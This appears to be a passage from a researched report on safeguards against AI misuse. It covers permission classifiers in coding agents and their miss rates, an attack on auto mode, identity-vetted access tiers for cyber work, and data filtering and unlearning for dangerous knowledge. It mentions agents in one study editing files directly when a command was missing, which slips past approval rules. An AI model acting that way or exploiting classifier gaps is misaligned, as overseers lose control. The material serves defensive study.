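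Vague requests are much harder for the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an agent in auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as cancelling some old jobs without saying which. The system let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Many were file edits that never reached the classifier, but among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because their test placed permitted and forbidden targets very close together. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

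The version Anthropic described in August did far better than the 1,053 testers on the commands they were shown. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

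It matters a great deal whether the classifier blocks an action itself or only decides when to ask a person. If it had passed suspicious commands to the same testers, and they had decided as they did in the study, only the 137 dangerous commands (13%) that both rejected would have been stopped. People would probably be more alert if they saw only flagged commands. But in Yan's study, a model chose 10 of the 18 actions to ask about, including all 7 that went too far, and participants still blocked only 53.9% of those 7.

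Letting a classifier decide instead of the user also brings back the problem of adaptive attackers, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed. Harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allows go ahead without anyone seeing them, and a method that works against one user may work against everyone with the same version. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This helps with an agent that keeps trying something forbidden, but not with actions the classifier misses.

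A better classifier may not be enough if the harm isn't visible in the command. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their dangerous tasks with an OpenAI model as the classifier, and 62.7% ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when the same model could see each command's observed effects. The figures don't measure Anthropic's classifier, but they suggest that what the approver can see may matter more than whether the approver is a person or a model.

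Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode is clearly better for someone who would otherwise switch the prompts off or approve nearly everything, but it may be worse for someone who checks every command carefully. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and recommends that people review changes to production infrastructure themselves.

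A team can combine human approval with a classifier. Claude Code applies most of a user's own permission rules before the classifier, so a rule can require a person's approval for every change to a production database, however safe the change looks. The rule has to cover every way of reaching the database, because the agents in Ji and colleagues' test often edited a file directly when the expected command was missing.

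## What can limit the harm when the harm is the answer itself?

Execution rails and human approval protect users from an agent that somebody else has deceived, but they do little against a user who wants dangerous knowledge. That user would approve the answer, and there is often no tool call for software to check. The output classifier is the last safeguard that could stop the answer, because the user can copy the text once it appears on the screen.

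Any control that doesn't rely on recognising a bad request has to apply before the request is made. A company can decide who may use a dangerous capability, try to leave the capability out of the model, or hold back the model's release.

### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the company's latest releases, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, still share one underlying model. Life scientists and security teams apply for Mythos through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers in the programme for security teams.

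| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

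Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number, and those that want Red Team Access must prove that they do red-team work, for example with a professional accreditation. No tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks, and approval for cyber work doesn't relax the biology safeguards.

OpenAI similarly restricts Astra, which it classed in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies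 that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI planned next to extend this access to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for defenders. In late November, its help page still listed Astra with standard safeguards for Blue members. Only Daybreak Red offered fewer refusals on Astra, and individuals can't apply for it. Independent researchers can use Astra to review and repair code, but they face more refusals in advanced work than approved companies do.

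### The public version still needs its classifiers

Vetting doesn't stop someone who signs up for the public version and gets past its safeguards, because that version has the capability too. Public Astra relies on refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

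Vetting can help the public safeguards indirectly, though. False positives mostly affect professionals, and if they have another way to get their work done, a company can make the public classifier stricter without hindering them as much.

However, approved accounts become worth stealing. As a made-up example, suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%, for an organisation with 25 users, and about 86% for a programme with 2,000. Some attackers will probably get into any programme large enough to serve most defenders.

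Both companies try to make stolen credentials less useful. An API key, the password a program uses to reach the model, works for whoever has it. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows long-lived keys in that tier. Individuals who join OpenAI's programme must own a physical security key, which a thief can't copy over the internet.

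Such measures don't stop people who share access on purpose. OpenAI forbids sharing and reselling access, and Anthropic keeps data by default to look for misuse. But when an approved employee passes on a friend's question, the request still comes from the right person and device. Anthropic also relies partly on customers' statements that they have controls such as background checks.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these programmes with the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. Identity checks don't prevent every fraud, but they give investigators a name. They also let a company restrict some users without cutting off everyone, which Anthropic couldn't do when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. However, users give up some privacy. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that an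 outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie data for Anthropic, which can view the records when needed, such as for an appeal.

### Giving people the result instead of the model

Some customers need a model's findings but not direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model. In Claude Security, an Anthropic product, Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask it to write an exploit.

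This limit is firmer than a classifier because the surrounding software determines what kind of answer the customer can receive. But an attacker could also use a list of flaws to decide where to look. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, and the protection would be much weaker if someone could scan a popular open-source program by claiming it as their own. The approach also suits narrow tasks best, so it would be a poor fit for a biologist who wants to talk through a failed experiment.

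### Leaving the knowledge out

A jailbreak can't extract facts that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce this kind of ignorance by removing material about biological threats from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 texts on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need another check and stayed in the training data.
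2. A small classifier read the others and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous topics.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught, about 8% of the total.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which they judged each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop.

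The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the missing material. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had usually failed within several hundred steps.

In absolute terms this isn't much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material is the bigger obstacle, because the collection they used cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions. That cost would stop many lone novices, but probably not a government or a group with its own experts.

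Filtering also fails when the model can get the missing facts from another source. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search could still help with anything it finds. The researchers point out that the user could have run the same search without the model, but that is less reassuring if the user needs help understanding the results.

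This weakness could be useful for a model that stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Someone who jailbroke the public version would find much less to extract than they would from Fable or Astra today.

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained on less toxic text, for example, haven't been consistently harder to turn toxic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. Cyber security is probably a poor candidate for filtering, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

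Filtering pretraining data looks more promising in biology, where some developers already do it. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and related organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and it is still unclear whether the results from language models apply to them.

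### Newer results on filtering

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

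The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest model tested is tiny compared with commercial ones. The researchers also tested whether a model without medical knowledge can still recognise a medical question well enough to refuse it. After refusal training, the models trained with medical tokens removed refused such questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data.

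Besides filtering training data, developers can actively suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) suggests that slow relearning need not be caused by missing knowledge. The study changed how some of the *Deep Ignorance* models store their numbers without changing their answers, and this made an unfiltered model learn more slowly than a filtered one. After the same fine-tuning, a slowed unfiltered model reached 42.7% accuracy on new test material, while an altered filtered model reached 54.0%. An attacker might therefore be able to speed up relearning. The result covers only these models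 and a limited amount of fine-tuning.

### Why unlearning wears off sooner

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would much rather remove knowledge from a finished one. Most methods for doing this, known as unlearning, train the model further so that only dangerous text scrambles its internal processing.

But the knowledge usually stays in the model. Jain and colleagues, cited in *Deep Ignorance*, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can remove the wrapper without the model having to relearn the facts. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods. A company that adapted such a model for its own business could remove the protection by accident. The filtered models gained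 no dangerous knowledge from the same articles.

It is less certain how much longer filtering lasts than methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of more than ten times. Rathi and Radford found that a model with tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as much text to recover as their unlearned model, but a model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, so a tenfold advantage isn't a safe general estimate. The two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures, which may explain the gap.

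Unlearning can still add some protection. Circuit breaking kept models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage, no defence or combination of defences held. That attack requires either control over the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or access to a service that lets customers fine-tune it, so someone who can only send prompts can't carry it out.

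### How long a delay lasts

Before Fable 5, Anthropic kept this class of model from the public. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release. The public version followed about two months later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that by 22 May Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That count shows how much defenders can find in a few weeks, but not how many of the flaws had been repaired.

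The main objection to delays, vetting and classifiers is that open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately. Its developer can't then ban users, update a classifier on their computers or withdraw the copies.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released the previous November. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it ran far fewer tests of that kind.

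Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, and the price would deter few attackers. A long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models.

If a classifier holds for c months and an equally capable open model appears after g months, the classifier protects that capability for

min(c, g)

months. If a jailbreak that the company can't fix starts circulating after one month, the classifier has bought one month. If the classifier holds for two years, it still buys only four to seven months at the July gap, because attackers can then switch to the open model. The company can use the same classifier on its next model, however, and keep attackers about that far behind for as long as it stays ahead.

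AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open one can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly, so the lead over open models may last longer.

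### Who can use the extra months

The time is most valuable to defenders who have the stronger model and can act on the flaws it finds. Suppose two organisations each find 1,000 flaws on the first day. One repairs 30% of its remaining flaws each month and the other repairs 5%. The table shows how many flaws each has left when attackers get an equally capable model.

| Months of delay | Flaws left at 30% a month | Flaws left at 5% a month |
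|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 950 |
| 4 | 240 | 815 |
| 7 | 82 | 698 |

A browser company with automatic updates might resemble the first organisation, and a hospital with old equipment the second. The hospital may be worse off for a while, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A weaker model may need longer, but it could still finish before a hospital installs the update, which can take months.

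Delaying attackers also helps ordinary people, even if every attacker eventually gets past the classifier. A fraud that a classifier prevents in March won't necessarily happen in September, and the intended victim may have better protection by then.

The months of delay help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a software update can't protect people from a disease. A delay helps if governments use it, for instance to prepare vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA. Otherwise a novice only has to wait. AISI's July tests covered only cyber skills, so the wait in biology could be shorter or longer. For AI capabilities in general, AISI cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

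Leaving the knowledge out of training is the only control described here that can still work after a model's weights are released, at least until someone trains the knowledge back in. But a company that filters the training data for its own closed model can't control what other developers publish. Attackers can choose among open models, so they would need only one capable model trained on unfiltered data.
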